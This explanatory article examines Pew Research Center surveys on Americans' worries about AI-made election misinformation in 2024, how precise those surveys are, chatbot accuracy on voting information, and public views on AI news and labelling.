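# Pew Research Center's surveys on AI, news, misinformation and the 2024 election

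## What did Americans expect AI to do to the 2024 campaign?

The US presidential election of November 2024 was the first since programs that write text and make realistic pictures, voices and video became widespread. Many people expected someone to use these programs to lie about the candidates. Nine or ten weeks before the vote, Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation, asked a large random sample of US adults what they thought would happen, and a majority were seriously worried. Pew has since asked Americans whether they can tell AI-made material from human work, and whether they get news and election information from chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

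Journalists quote Pew's numbers as what Americans think, so it matters who pays for the polling and who answers. According to Pew Research Center's *Our Funding* (2012), a web page last revised in June 2026, most of the money comes from The Pew Charitable Trusts, a charity in Philadelphia. Other philanthropists and institutions give the rest, and governments and parties give nothing. Pew takes no policy positions and says that its own staff choose what to study. An older version of *Our Funding* traces the charity's oil fortune to seven trusts that the children of Joseph N. Pew, founder of the Sun Oil Company, set up between 1948 and 1979. The Pew Charitable Trusts moved into polling in 1995, when the Times Mirror Center took the Pew name, and created the present Center as a separate nonprofit subsidiary in 2004.

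### Who answers Pew's surveys

Pew asks most of its questions about US opinion through the American Trends Panel, a group of roughly 10,000 adults who take its surveys regularly. People can join only by invitation. Since 2018, Pew has written to households at addresses drawn at random from the Postal Service's master list, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*. The adult in each household with the next birthday takes a first survey, and at the end Pew invites that person to join. Panelists answer online or by phone and receive a small payment for each survey.

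Most of the people Pew tries to recruit never take the survey. Pew Research Center's *How Voters Expect Harris’ and Trump’s Policies to Affect Different Groups* (2024), which covers other questions from the same survey, gives the rate at each stage. The recruitment surveys had a response rate of 11%. Of the respondents Pew then invited to join its panel, 73% agreed, and 35% of those were still active when the survey began. Of the active panelists, 91% took it. Together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of about 2.6%, which Pew rounds to 3%. The 91% rate covers only people who were already in the habit of answering Pew's surveys.

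Pew corrects for the losses by weighting. If some group makes up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each answer from that group counts double. Pew matches the sample to the country on age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, voter registration, volunteering, religion, party and how often people use the internet. Weighting corrects only for traits that Pew can measure and match. In 2021, Pew tested three panels of this kind, including its own. All three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even after weighting for voter registration and volunteering. So politically engaged people are still over-represented. If they worry more or less than other people about faked campaign material, Pew's figures on that subject will be a little too high or too low.

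An opt-in poll surveys people who volunteered or answered an advertisement, rather than people chosen at random. The 2021 test compared three opt-in samples and the three random panels, each with about 5,000 people, against 28 facts known from government data. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the panels. For adults under 30, the average error was 11.2 points for the opt-in samples and 3.6 for the panels, based on a slightly shorter list of facts.

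Much of the difference seems to come from people who click through surveys for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in respondents trap questions in November 2024. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a social media platform that does not exist, and 18% fell for at least one of the four traps. Such respondents often claim to be young, which makes the figures for young people especially unreliable. An opt-in poll by YouGov and The Economist appeared to show considerable Holocaust denial among young Americans, but Pew then asked its own panel and found very little, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*.

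Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random recruitment is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. They work for a firm that sells both random and opt-in samples, while Pew has an interest in defending its own panel. The 3% lends their view some support, since a random sample that loses nearly everyone depends heavily on weighting. Courtney Kennedy, who runs methods at Pew, accepts a fair amount of this. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, she says that some randomly recruited polls with poor weighting have been far off in recent elections, and that opt-in polls can produce similar results when the subject is the opinion of all adults. A decent opt-in poll might therefore have come close to Pew's national figures on AI and the campaign, but the method matters most for the figures on people under 30.

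### What Pew asked, and what people answered

Pew ran the survey from 26 August to 2 September 2024. Of the 9,720 adults who took part, 9,440 answered online and 280 by phone, in English or Spanish. Shanay Gracia wrote up the results that September in Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024).

No one answered every question in that write-up, because Pew used a split form, which gives each random half of the sample different questions. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 153 September 2024 Final Topline* (2024) (a topline is the document with a survey's exact wording and the share choosing each answer) shows that 4,878 people got two questions about AI and the other 4,842 got two about technology companies.

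The AI half first read a definition. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 153 September 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2024) describes AI there as something designed to learn and do what people normally do, such as recognising speech or pictures, holding text chats, and making videos and images. Pew then asked respondents to think about how AI might be used in the presidential campaign, and whether that would be mostly for good purposes, mostly for bad ones, or about equally for both. "Not sure" was on the list too. They answered:

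- mostly for bad purposes: 39%
- about equally for good and bad: 27%
- mostly for good purposes: 5%
- not sure: 28%

More than a quarter of Americans were not sure how AI would be used in the campaign. Among those who gave a view, about 55% expected mostly bad uses and 7% expected mostly good ones. Pew randomly swapped the order of "good" and "bad", so the imbalance does not come from which one people read first.

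Pew then asked respondents how concerned they were that people or organisations trying to influence the election would use AI to make and spread fake or misleading information about the candidates and campaigns.

- extremely concerned: 30%
- very concerned: 27%
- somewhat concerned: 25%
- not too concerned: 5%
- not at all concerned: 1%
- not sure: 10%

Another 1% gave no answer. Pew's headline figure of 57% combines the top two answers, which are together called "highly concerned" here. Adding the quarter of the public who were "somewhat concerned" brings the total to 82%. Both figures are fair, but it is easy to choose "somewhat concerned" when a pollster brings up something unpleasant, so Pew was right to lead with 57%. Only 6% were not too concerned or not at all concerned.

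The same people answered the questions about concern and expected uses. Since 57% were highly concerned and only 39% expected mostly bad uses, at least 18% of adults were highly concerned without expecting mostly bad uses. These views are compatible, because someone can think that campaigns will mostly use AI to draft emails and still dread one convincing fake.

The 57% figure also doesn't show how much of the concern was about AI and how much was about lying in politics, because Pew did not ask how worried people were about campaign lies made without AI. Nor did Pew ask whether people thought the fakes would fool anyone or change the election result.

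Other pollsters got similar numbers with different questions. The Associated Press' *Most adults think AI will add to election misinformation in 2024* reports a late 2023 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 58% thought AI tools would increase the spread of false and misleading information in the coming elections and 6% thought they would reduce it. The Washington Times (2024) reported in May on a survey from Elon University in North Carolina, in which 78% thought it likely that someone would abuse AI to influence the outcome, 39% expected AI to harm the election process and 5% expected it to help. Those last two figures match Pew's exactly, but this is partly luck, because Elon asked about the effect on the process and Pew asked about the purposes people would use AI for. Still, all three pollsters found many pessimists and very few optimists, so Pew's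 wording probably didn't produce the result.

### How precise the 57% is

Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, explain the margin of error as wiggle room, the range in which the true answer probably lies. It allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. For a share p among n respondents, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( d × p × (1 − p) / n )

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that over many repeated samples, about 19 in 20 would give a result within the margin of the true value. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, which gives the largest margin. The design effect, d, measures how much precision the survey loses compared with a simple random sample of the same size, mainly because some people's answers count for more than others'.

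Take the 4,878 people who got the AI questions. With d at 1, as if everyone counted equally, the margin would be 1.4 points. Pew's methodology gives 1.9 for a half-sample. Pew prints no design effect, but one can work it out from those two numbers: (1.9 / 1.4)² is about 1.8. The full sample of 9,720, with a published margin of 1.3, gives about 1.7, and rounding accounts for the difference. Put 1.8 back into the formula and the sum is

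1.96 × √( 1.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 4,878 ) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points either way. Weighting has made 4,878 people about as informative as 2,700 in a simple random sample.

The share of highly concerned adults was probably between 55% and 59%, a majority even at the low end. The full sample of 9,720 given in Pew's write-up has a margin of error of 1.3 points, which is too small for any of the results here.

Even 1.9 points understates the likely error, because the formula covers only sampling chance. Pew Research Center warns that question wording and practical difficulties can also add error. In the 2021 test, the random panels were off by an average of 2.6 points, though with samples of about the same size, chance alone should rarely produce a miss as big as 2. Nobody can check the 57% the same way, because there is no government record of how worried people are.

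### Older people worried more

Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers about AI in the campaign, but answers differed by age. Among people aged 65 and over, 68% were highly concerned, compared with 48% of those under 30.

Pew Research Center notes elsewhere that margins of error are wider for subgroups, and wider still for the difference between two figures. It published no margins by age for this survey. If each group had only 500 people, a pessimistic assumption, and the same design effect of 1.8, the margin on the difference would be about 8 points. The gap is 20 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

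Older Americans were more worried about what AI would do in the campaign, but oddly, all age groups were about equally likely to expect mostly bad uses. The groups differed in their other answers. Among people under 30, 35% expected good and bad uses in equal measure and 17% were not sure. Among people 65 and over, 20% expected an equal mix and 39% were not sure. Some older Americans must have been both worried and unsure, since the 68% who were worried and the 39% who were unsure add up to more than 100%.

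Older Americans may have worried more because the technology was unfamiliar to them. If that explains the gap, people who were unsure should have been more worried than others their age. Pew could check this, because the same people answered both questions, but its write-up does not give that breakdown. Many other things also vary with age, such as interest in elections, and Pew's age figures do not adjust for them. A single survey also cannot separate the effect of being old from the effect of belonging to a particular generation.

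Some of the age gap in 2024 may have had nothing to do with AI, since Pew found a smaller one in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans are confident in tech companies to prevent misuse* reports that only 22% of people 65 and over had any real confidence in the companies to prevent election misuse, compared with 32% of those under 30. Older people were also more likely to hold the companies responsible, by 79% to 70%. This is weak evidence, because the questions differ from those asked in 2024 and the gaps are about half as wide.

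### What people expected of the technology companies

Pew repeated those questions in 2024 with the other half of its sample. In that group, 77% said technology companies such as Facebook, X, TikTok and Google have a responsibility to stop people from misusing their platforms to influence the presidential election. Twenty percent were confident that the companies would do so (3% very confident and 17% somewhat confident).

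Pew first asked both questions in 2018, which gives them a history that the AI questions lack:

| Survey | Companies have a responsibility | Very or somewhat confident | Not at all confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept.–Oct. 2018 | 76% | 33% | 22% |
| January 2020 | 78% | 25% | 31% |
| July–Aug. 2020 | 75% | 27% | 31% |
| Aug.–Sept. 2024 | 77% | 20% | 32% |

Every change in the responsibility column is small enough to be chance, but confidence fell by 13 points, far more than chance would explain. The wording changed slightly, since Pew Research Center's *Wave 38 Final Topline* (2018) shows that in 2018 Pew named only Facebook, Twitter and Google, and asked about a midterm election for Congress. That probably doesn't explain much of the drop.

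The decline is hard to interpret as a judgment about AI, because neither question mentions AI and "misuse" could mean fake accounts, foreign propaganda, biased moderation or anything else a respondent had in mind. Foreign governments were an obvious possibility in 2018, when 67% of those Pew asked in that year's survey thought it at least somewhat likely that Russia or another foreign government would try to influence the midterms.

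The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the decline. Confidence dropped 8 points between autumn 2018 and January 2020, long before most people had used a chatbot. The entire rise in the share with no confidence at all, from 22% to 31%, happened in the same period. Confidence fell a further 7 points between the summer of 2020 and 2024. AI may have contributed to that later drop, but so may Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter or the addition of TikTok to the survey question.

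The survey can't show whether the people who worried most about AI fakes were also the ones who had no confidence in the companies, because it used a split form and nobody answered both sets of questions.

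## Did AI matter in the election as people feared?

AI can mislead voters when someone uses it to create deliberate falsehoods or when a chatbot answers a voter's question incorrectly. The 57% who were highly concerned in 2024 were asked about deliberate falsehoods. Pew asked about election information from chatbots in other surveys, in February 2024 and October 2026.

### The fakes of 2024

The best-known case came two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, when thousands of voters got a phone call in which a voice like President Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The call was a deepfake, which is a realistic picture, video or audio clip, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, paid someone to make it and said he wanted to warn people about AI.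 Biden won the primary easily. The federal communications regulator later fined Kramer $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of criminal charges after that.

Many of the fake images that spread widely were less convincing. In August, Donald Trump posted a picture of Kamala Harris addressing a communist rally, which few people are likely to have mistaken for a photograph. He also posted AI pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Swift mentioned the pictures when she endorsed Harris three weeks later.

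That same month, Trump said that Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a large crowd at Detroit's airport. The crowd was real; thousands of people saw it, and journalists took their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). People who called the photo a fake pointed out that Harris's plane showed no reflection of the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. Once people know that AI can fake photographs, politicians can dismiss real ones, a benefit that researchers call the "liar's dividend."

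The August episodes all came shortly before Pew began its survey on 26 August, so some respondents probably had them in mind.

MacKenzie reports in *Polling Shows Most Voters Say They've Been Exposed to AI Misinformation* that by October, 55% of registered voters said they had seen AI-generated fake information about the election. Morning Consult ran the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy. The figure is a poor measure of how many fakes there were, because it would include people who wrongly took the Detroit photo for a fake and miss people who believed a deepfake.

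### The argument that AI changed little

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the fullest case that people overestimated the danger. Simon and Altay, who study media and misinformation, argue that AI did not have the outsized effect on the 2024 elections that many had predicted. They argue that older influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more.

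Much of their evidence is about persuasion in general, and it is strong. They cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2017 review of 40 field experiments on US campaigning, which found an average effect of zero on whom people chose in general elections. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine more experiments and again found an average effect of zero. In another study, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. A third team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. This changed neither turnout nor what people thought of the candidates.

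Simon and Altay then break the fear of a flood of AI falsehoods into three steps: AI has to produce more misinformation than reliable information, people have to see it, and it has to persuade them. They think most AI misinformation fails at the second step, because voters have limited attention and campaigns already swamp them with messages. Most people also get their political news from a few sources they trust, and those sources rarely carry a stranger's fake video.

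They also argue that better fakes don't make misinformation much more persuasive. People who want to believe something false about a candidate will accept a crude edit, an old photo with a new caption, or a plain lie. Viewers also give more weight to the source than to the picture quality, so they will believe a shaky phone video from the BBC before a polished one from an unknown account. Using AI to improve the video doesn't give that account the BBC's reputation.

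This makes it unlikely that AI decided the 2024 election, but the experiments mostly tested ordinary campaign messages. The New Hampshire call gave Biden's supporters a false reason to stay at home two days before the vote, rather than trying to change their opinion of him. The finding that ads rarely change minds is weak evidence of whether a false instruction like this can keep people from the polls.

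### Harms other than changed votes

Several critics think votes are the wrong measure of whether AI mattered. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, says he is less worried that AI will dupe people than that bad actors will dismiss something real as a deepfake, as happened with the Detroit crowd. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, adds that a fake can have a lasting emotional effect even on people who know it is fake.

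Simon and Altay accept that weak, indirect effects are possible, including damage to the quality of political debate. They also argue that alarm about AI could itself lower people's trust in democracy. That is a fair point, since the liar's dividend depends on people having heard that fakes are everywhere. But the harm remains even if alarm is another cause of it, and nobody has a good measure of how much trust was lost in 2024 or why.

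Another weakness is that researchers can only count the fakes that someone recognised, and AI-written text often leaves no reliable trace. Simon and Altay themselves say that AI's part in producing content is hard to quantify. I think this matters little for fakes that millions of people saw, because journalists check those, but it matters more for fakes in phone calls and private group chats.

Experiments on deepfakes do not settle the dispute. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study that reached that conclusion. But if real political ads barely sway voters outside a laboratory, an equally effective deepfake may barely sway them either.

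### Why the worry was neither right nor wrong

Concern depends on how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is, so someone who worries about a house fire isn't mistaken just because the year passes without one. Pew did not ask people for a probability. It asked about the fear that people would use AI to spread falsehoods about the candidates, and some did. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* addresses a different question, whether those falsehoods had much influence on the result. A person could therefore have been extremely concerned in August 2024 and fully agree with the paper a year later.

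Simon and Altay offer a reason why people might worry a lot even if the effects are small. People tend to think others are easier to fool than they are themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Pew's question can't test this, because it did not separate fear of being fooled oneself from fear that other voters would be fooled.

### Asking a chatbot about the election

Chatbots were getting basic voting rules wrong in early 2024. Fortune (2024) reported on a test by the AI Democracy Projects, run by a news outlet and a research lab, in which four of five chatbots wrongly said that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before the election. Nevada has allowed Election Day registration since 2019.

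Few people were relying on such answers. From 7 to 11 February 2024, Pew Research Center (2024) asked 10,133 adults how much they trusted information from ChatGPT about the presidential election:

- a great deal or quite a bit: 2%
- some: 10%
- not too much: 18%
- none at all: 20%
- not sure: 15%
- had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT: 34%

Pew found that 38% of adults had little or no trust in ChatGPT. It calculated that share from all adults, including the 34% who had never heard of ChatGPT and were not asked about trust. Among the 66% who had heard of it, about 58% (38 / 66) had little or no trust. The same adjustment raises the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust to only 3%.

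Many of the adults who distrusted ChatGPT's election information had never used ChatGPT. In the same survey, Pew asked a random half of the sample whether they had ever used it, and 23% had. Even if all of those users distrusted its election information, another 15% of adults must have distrusted it without ever using ChatGPT. Pew asked the other half, 5,083 people, whether they had used ChatGPT for information about the election, and 2% had.

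By the autumn of 2026 the figure was higher. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, about three weeks before the midterm elections for Congress. In it, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives the purposes, and people could name more than one:

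- candidates' positions on issues: 76%
- checking things they had heard or read elsewhere: 71%
- candidates' lives and careers: 65%
- suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for: 40%
- registration, polling places or voting by mail: 40%

These are shares of the 427 people who used chatbots for election information, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. About 3% of all adults asked a chatbot for help choosing a candidate, and about 3% asked one how to vote.

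Pew's figures of 2% in 2024 and 8% in 2026 come from different questions, so they don't show that use quadrupled. In 2024, nine months before the vote, Pew asked only about ChatGPT and whether people had ever used it for election information. In 2026, when the campaign was nearly over, it asked about chatbots in general. The broader wording and later timing would both raise the number, but a midterm usually interests fewer people than a presidential race, which could lower it.

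A large part of the rise comes from more people using chatbots. About half of adults now do, and Fingerlakes1.com reports that 15% of those users were asking about the election. The equivalent for February 2024 is roughly 9%, found by dividing the 2% by the 23% who had ever used ChatGPT, though rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 6% to 11%.

The 8% figure probably leaves out many people who read AI answers without opening a chatbot. Google puts AI summaries above its search results, and 60% of adults say they read them, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

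### How often the answers were wrong

States United, a nonprofit that works on election administration, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice. In September and October 2025, its researchers asked how to register to vote and when the elections were in six states. They checked 497 answers against official state websites and found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 more answers to a wider range of questions in three states and found no errors.

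That improvement is less complete than it sounds, partly because Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links midway through the second round. Those lists made no claims about deadlines or other details that could be marked wrong. At least 79 of the 402 answers were only links, and many of the others left out information. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT omitted at least one declared candidate 89% of the time, mostly because Arizona had a large field that was still changing. It mentioned the state's election website in only 39% of its answers.

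Other researchers found many errors later in the year. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by NPR, describes a test of seven AI products by the consultancy Dewey Square Group. In October, 13.9% of their answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections.

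The rates range from 0% to 36% largely because the researchers asked different things. A general election date is easier to check than a disputed claim about a candidate. The 5.9% rate is the most useful one for a voter trying to register. If 3% of adults, or about 8 million people, each asked one question about how to vote, errors at that rate would give nearly half a million of them a potentially harmful answer. This estimate is rough because it treats all seven products as equally popular and doesn't account for the many people who would notice the mistake in time. It still suggests that wrong answers could reach far more people than the New Hampshire call did.

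Chatbots can also repeat deliberate fakes. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. This is a problem for Simon and Altay's point about sources, because many people trust Google but have no reason to trust an unknown account.

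### Did the worry last?

Pew does not appear to have repeated its 2024 question about AI falsehoods before the 2026 midterms, so there is no direct way to tell whether the 57% has risen or fallen. The nearest substitute is a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which asked some of the same questions in the summers of 2024 and 2026. These results come from AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026):

| Share of US adults | 2024 | 2026 |
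|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI's effect on how they get information | 52% | 47% |
| Not very or not at all confident that information from AI is reliable | 64% | 49% |
| Find it easy to know whether what candidates say is true | 36% | 25% |

AP-NORC surveyed 1,036 people in 2026, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, and about as many in 2024. A change of less than about 6 points between the two polls could be due to chance, and the fall in concern is smaller than that. The other two changes are much larger. People have become less doubtful about information from AI and less sure that they can tell when a candidate is lying. The question about candidates did not mention AI, so AI may have little to do with the decline in confidence.

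A poll for Scripps News came closer to the subject of Pew's question. Rafferty (2026), in *Scripps News poll*, reported in October that 40% of voters said AI political ads had fooled them during the campaign. An updated version of the story the same day put the figure at 43%. Neither figure measures how many voters were deceived, because people can only report the times they found out. Some may also have counted ads that only confused them. Talker Research, which ran the poll, usually relies on opt-in samples.

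Neither poll can substitute for asking Pew's question again. Scripps asked about something that had already happened to people, while Pew asked what they feared would happen. AP-NORC draws its sample at random, as Pew does, but it asked about AI and information in general and made people choose between concern and excitement. Someone who was very concerned about fake campaign videos but delighted with AI search could have answered "neither". The difference between Pew's 57% and AP-NORC's 47% therefore doesn't show that concern fell, and AP-NORC's figures suggest that general unease about AI and information has changed little since 2024.

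## What do Americans think of AI-made news, and do they want AI content labelled?

Pew Research Center's *Americans largely foresee AI having negative effects on news, journalists* reports that about half of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the news people get over the next 20 years (24% very negative, 26% somewhat negative). Only 10% expected a positive effect, while 23% expected equally good and bad effects and 16% were not sure. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from 12 to 18 August 2024.

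General dislike of AI doesn't fully explain these answers. Even among people who thought AI would be good for the country, only 34% thought it would be good for the news, and 27% thought it would be bad. It is harder to tell how much of the pessimism was about journalism itself, since someone who already thinks the news is getting worse might expect any new technology to speed up the decline.

In the same survey, 59% said AI would lead to fewer jobs for journalists over the next 20 years, and 5% said it would lead to more. Fewer people thought AI was already good at the work: 41% said it would do a worse job than a journalist of writing a news story, 19% said a better job, and 20% said about the same. Someone could expect job losses and still think AI writes worse than journalists, because AI could improve in 20 years, and a publisher might accept worse articles if they cost almost nothing.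 The comparison with journalists is probably more out of date than the forecasts, since it was about what AI could do in August 2024.

Two-thirds of adults (66%) were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and another 26% were somewhat concerned. That question covers anything AI might get wrong, including medical advice, so it only roughly measures concern about news.

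### What AI experts expected

Pew put many of the same questions to 1,013 people who work on AI or study it. These results come from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*:

| Expectation for the next 20 years | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US overall | 56% | 17% |
| AI will be good for the news people get | 18% | 10% |
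| AI will harm the news people get | 56% | 51% |
| AI will be good for elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI will harm elections | 61% | 50% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs for journalists | 60% | 59% |

The experts were more than three times as likely as the public to think AI would be good for the country, but they were about as pessimistic as the public about its effect on news and elections. This makes it harder to dismiss the public's pessimism on those two subjects as fear of an unfamiliar technology.

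More experts (61%) than members of the public (50%) expected AI to harm elections, possibly because more experts had an opinion. Among the public, 23% were not sure what AI would do to elections, and 65% of the rest expected harm (50 / 77). Only 6% of experts were unsure about AI's overall effect. If the same share were unsure about elections, then 65% of experts with a view also expected harm (61 / 94).

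To find its experts, Pew Research Center listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, which ranged from academic meetings to trade shows. It removed people living outside the United States and found email addresses for 7,933 of the rest. The first invitations brought so few replies that Pew rewrote them and began offering a $25 gift card. About one in eight of the 7,933 completed the survey.

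Brian Kennedy, a senior researcher at Pew Research Center, says in an interview with the center that the results represent only the experts who responded. Pew couldn't weight their answers as it does the public's, because nobody has reliable figures on how many AI experts are women or academics, for example. The mix of respondents matters because 63% of the men but only 36% of the women thought AI would be good for the country. Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the respondents were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%.

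### Getting news from chatbots

Despite the pessimism, the share of adults who got news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in the year to August 2026, according to Haner (2026), *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*. Most adults (65%) never got news this way, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other sources of news.

The share of adults who get news from chatbots depends heavily on how Pew asks. In August 2026, 35% of adults said they did so at least rarely. Six months earlier, Pew had asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question about whether they ever use chatbots to get news, and those who said yes made up only 13% of all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). People who had done it once or twice probably answered "no" to the earlier question and "rarely" to the later one, since the number of users is unlikely to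 have nearly tripled in six months.

Of those who ever get news from chatbots, 57% said they at least sometimes came across inaccurate information. About half said so in an August 2025 survey. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in that survey, a third of users found it difficult to determine what was true, 24% found it easy, and 42% were not sure.

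People can report only the errors they notice, and they probably miss many. Pew Research Center describes a study in which 45% of 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news had at least one significant problem. At that rate, anyone who regularly gets news from a chatbot should often run into problems, but only 16% of users in 2025 said they often saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an answer can have a significant problem without being false.

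Felix Simon, the co-author of *Don't Panic (Yet)*, has a plausible explanation for why people use a source that they sometimes catch making mistakes. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reports on a survey in nine countries, including the United States, in which 64% said they used AI because it gave them faster and easier answers. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Still, 72% of the people who used AI for news trusted it.

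Far more people come across AI when they search the web. In August 2026, 59% of adults said they often saw AI summaries in search results, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*), so many people who never ask a chatbot about the news may still read an AI version of it. Some of them will read only the summary, as people were less likely to visit other websites when Google showed them one (Lieb, 2025, *Google users are less likely to click on links*).

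### Telling AI content from human work

In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults how important it was for them to be able to tell whether pictures, video and text were made by AI or people. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), 46% said extremely important and 30% said very important, which together make Pew's headline figure of 76%.

Pew also asked people how confident they were that they could tell whether something was made by AI. Only 12% were extremely or very confident, 35% were somewhat confident, and 53% were not too confident or not at all confident. *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, from a survey a few weeks later by another pollster, Verasight, reports that 57% were at least somewhat confident, compared with 47% in Pew's survey. Verasight finds some of its panel through online advertising, and people who join that way may be more comfortable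 with AI. It also offered different answer options, including "not sure".

The 76% may also make the subject seem more pressing than it is to most people. In the same survey, 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high, and Pew asked half of them to give the main reason in their own words. Of those asked, 22% said AI would make people lazy or dependent, about 11% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is real, and another 6% mentioned misinformation. Many people who call it very important to be able to spot AI content apparently don't think of it first among the dangers of AI.

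### Has Pew asked whether people want labels?

The 76% figure is about people's own ability to recognise AI content, and doesn't measure support for a law that makes companies label it. Someone who thinks it is important to tell the difference might want labels, better detection software or lessons at school, or might not want the government involved at all.

Journalists have treated wanting to detect AI content as the same thing as wanting it labelled. In *Pew*, a Search Engine Journal article for online marketers, Matt Southern wrote that 76% of Americans "want AI content labeled". Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) presents that figure under a heading about detecting AI content and doesn't mention labels.

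Pew does not appear to have ever asked Americans directly whether companies should have to label AI content. The questions it has published from its main AI surveys of June 2025 and February 2026 include nothing on labels, though it has held back some questions from the second survey. It has asked about three related things:

- **Crediting sources.** In February 2024, 54% said that AI programs need to credit the sources they rely on, 14% said they don't, and about a third were not sure, as Pew Research Center reported. Support rose to 75% for cases where a program repeats a journalist's work almost word for word.
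- **Restricting altered videos.** A Pew survey in 2019 covered limits on altered videos, several years before ChatGPT.
- **Restricting false information.** In 2025, 60% said technology companies should restrict false information online even if this limits freedom of information, according to Pew Research Center's *Fake AI images and videos blur the reality of Iran war*.

None of these shows whether Americans want AI content labelled. A chatbot could credit every source in an article, and a website could then publish it without saying that AI wrote it. Limits on false information would apply to lies written by people but not to accurate articles written by AI, which a labelling rule would cover.

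Verasight did ask directly, in a survey of 1,509 adults in July and August 2025. *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* reports that 71% favoured requiring clear labels on content that AI had generated or heavily modified, and 6% opposed it. So Southern's article was probably right about what most Americans want, even though Pew hadn't found it. The support may be weaker than it looks, because labels sound harmless and the question didn't mention any downsides or specify who would enforce the rule or how much editing counts as heavy.

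### Wanting disclosure and punishing it

A label can hurt whoever uses it. In the June 2025 survey, Pew described seven situations and asked people how they would feel on finding out that AI was involved. In most of them, the person had already liked the thing or found it helpful. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* covers all seven:

| What AI did | Would feel worse | No change | Would feel better |
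|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a candidate's speech | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| Decides on a loan application | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Wrote a news article | 56% | 36% | 7% |
| Made a painting | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| Recommended a medical treatment | 45% | 41% | 13% |
| Answered a customer service query | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| Created a song | 38% | 58% | 3% |

"Worse" means something slightly different in each row. For the speech, it means feeling less favourable toward the candidate. For the news article, it means feeling less confident in what they had learned from it, as 56% said they would. Pew's write-up describes the 7% who reacted well as liking the article more, but the question was about confidence. Feeling less confident is a more specific complaint than liking the article less, and a reasonable one if people think AI makes things up.

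Concern about accuracy is a weaker explanation for the reaction to the speech, because Pew didn't say whether the speech was true. Perhaps people want candidates to use their own words. But many politicians read speeches their staff wrote, and Pew didn't ask how people would feel about finding that out.

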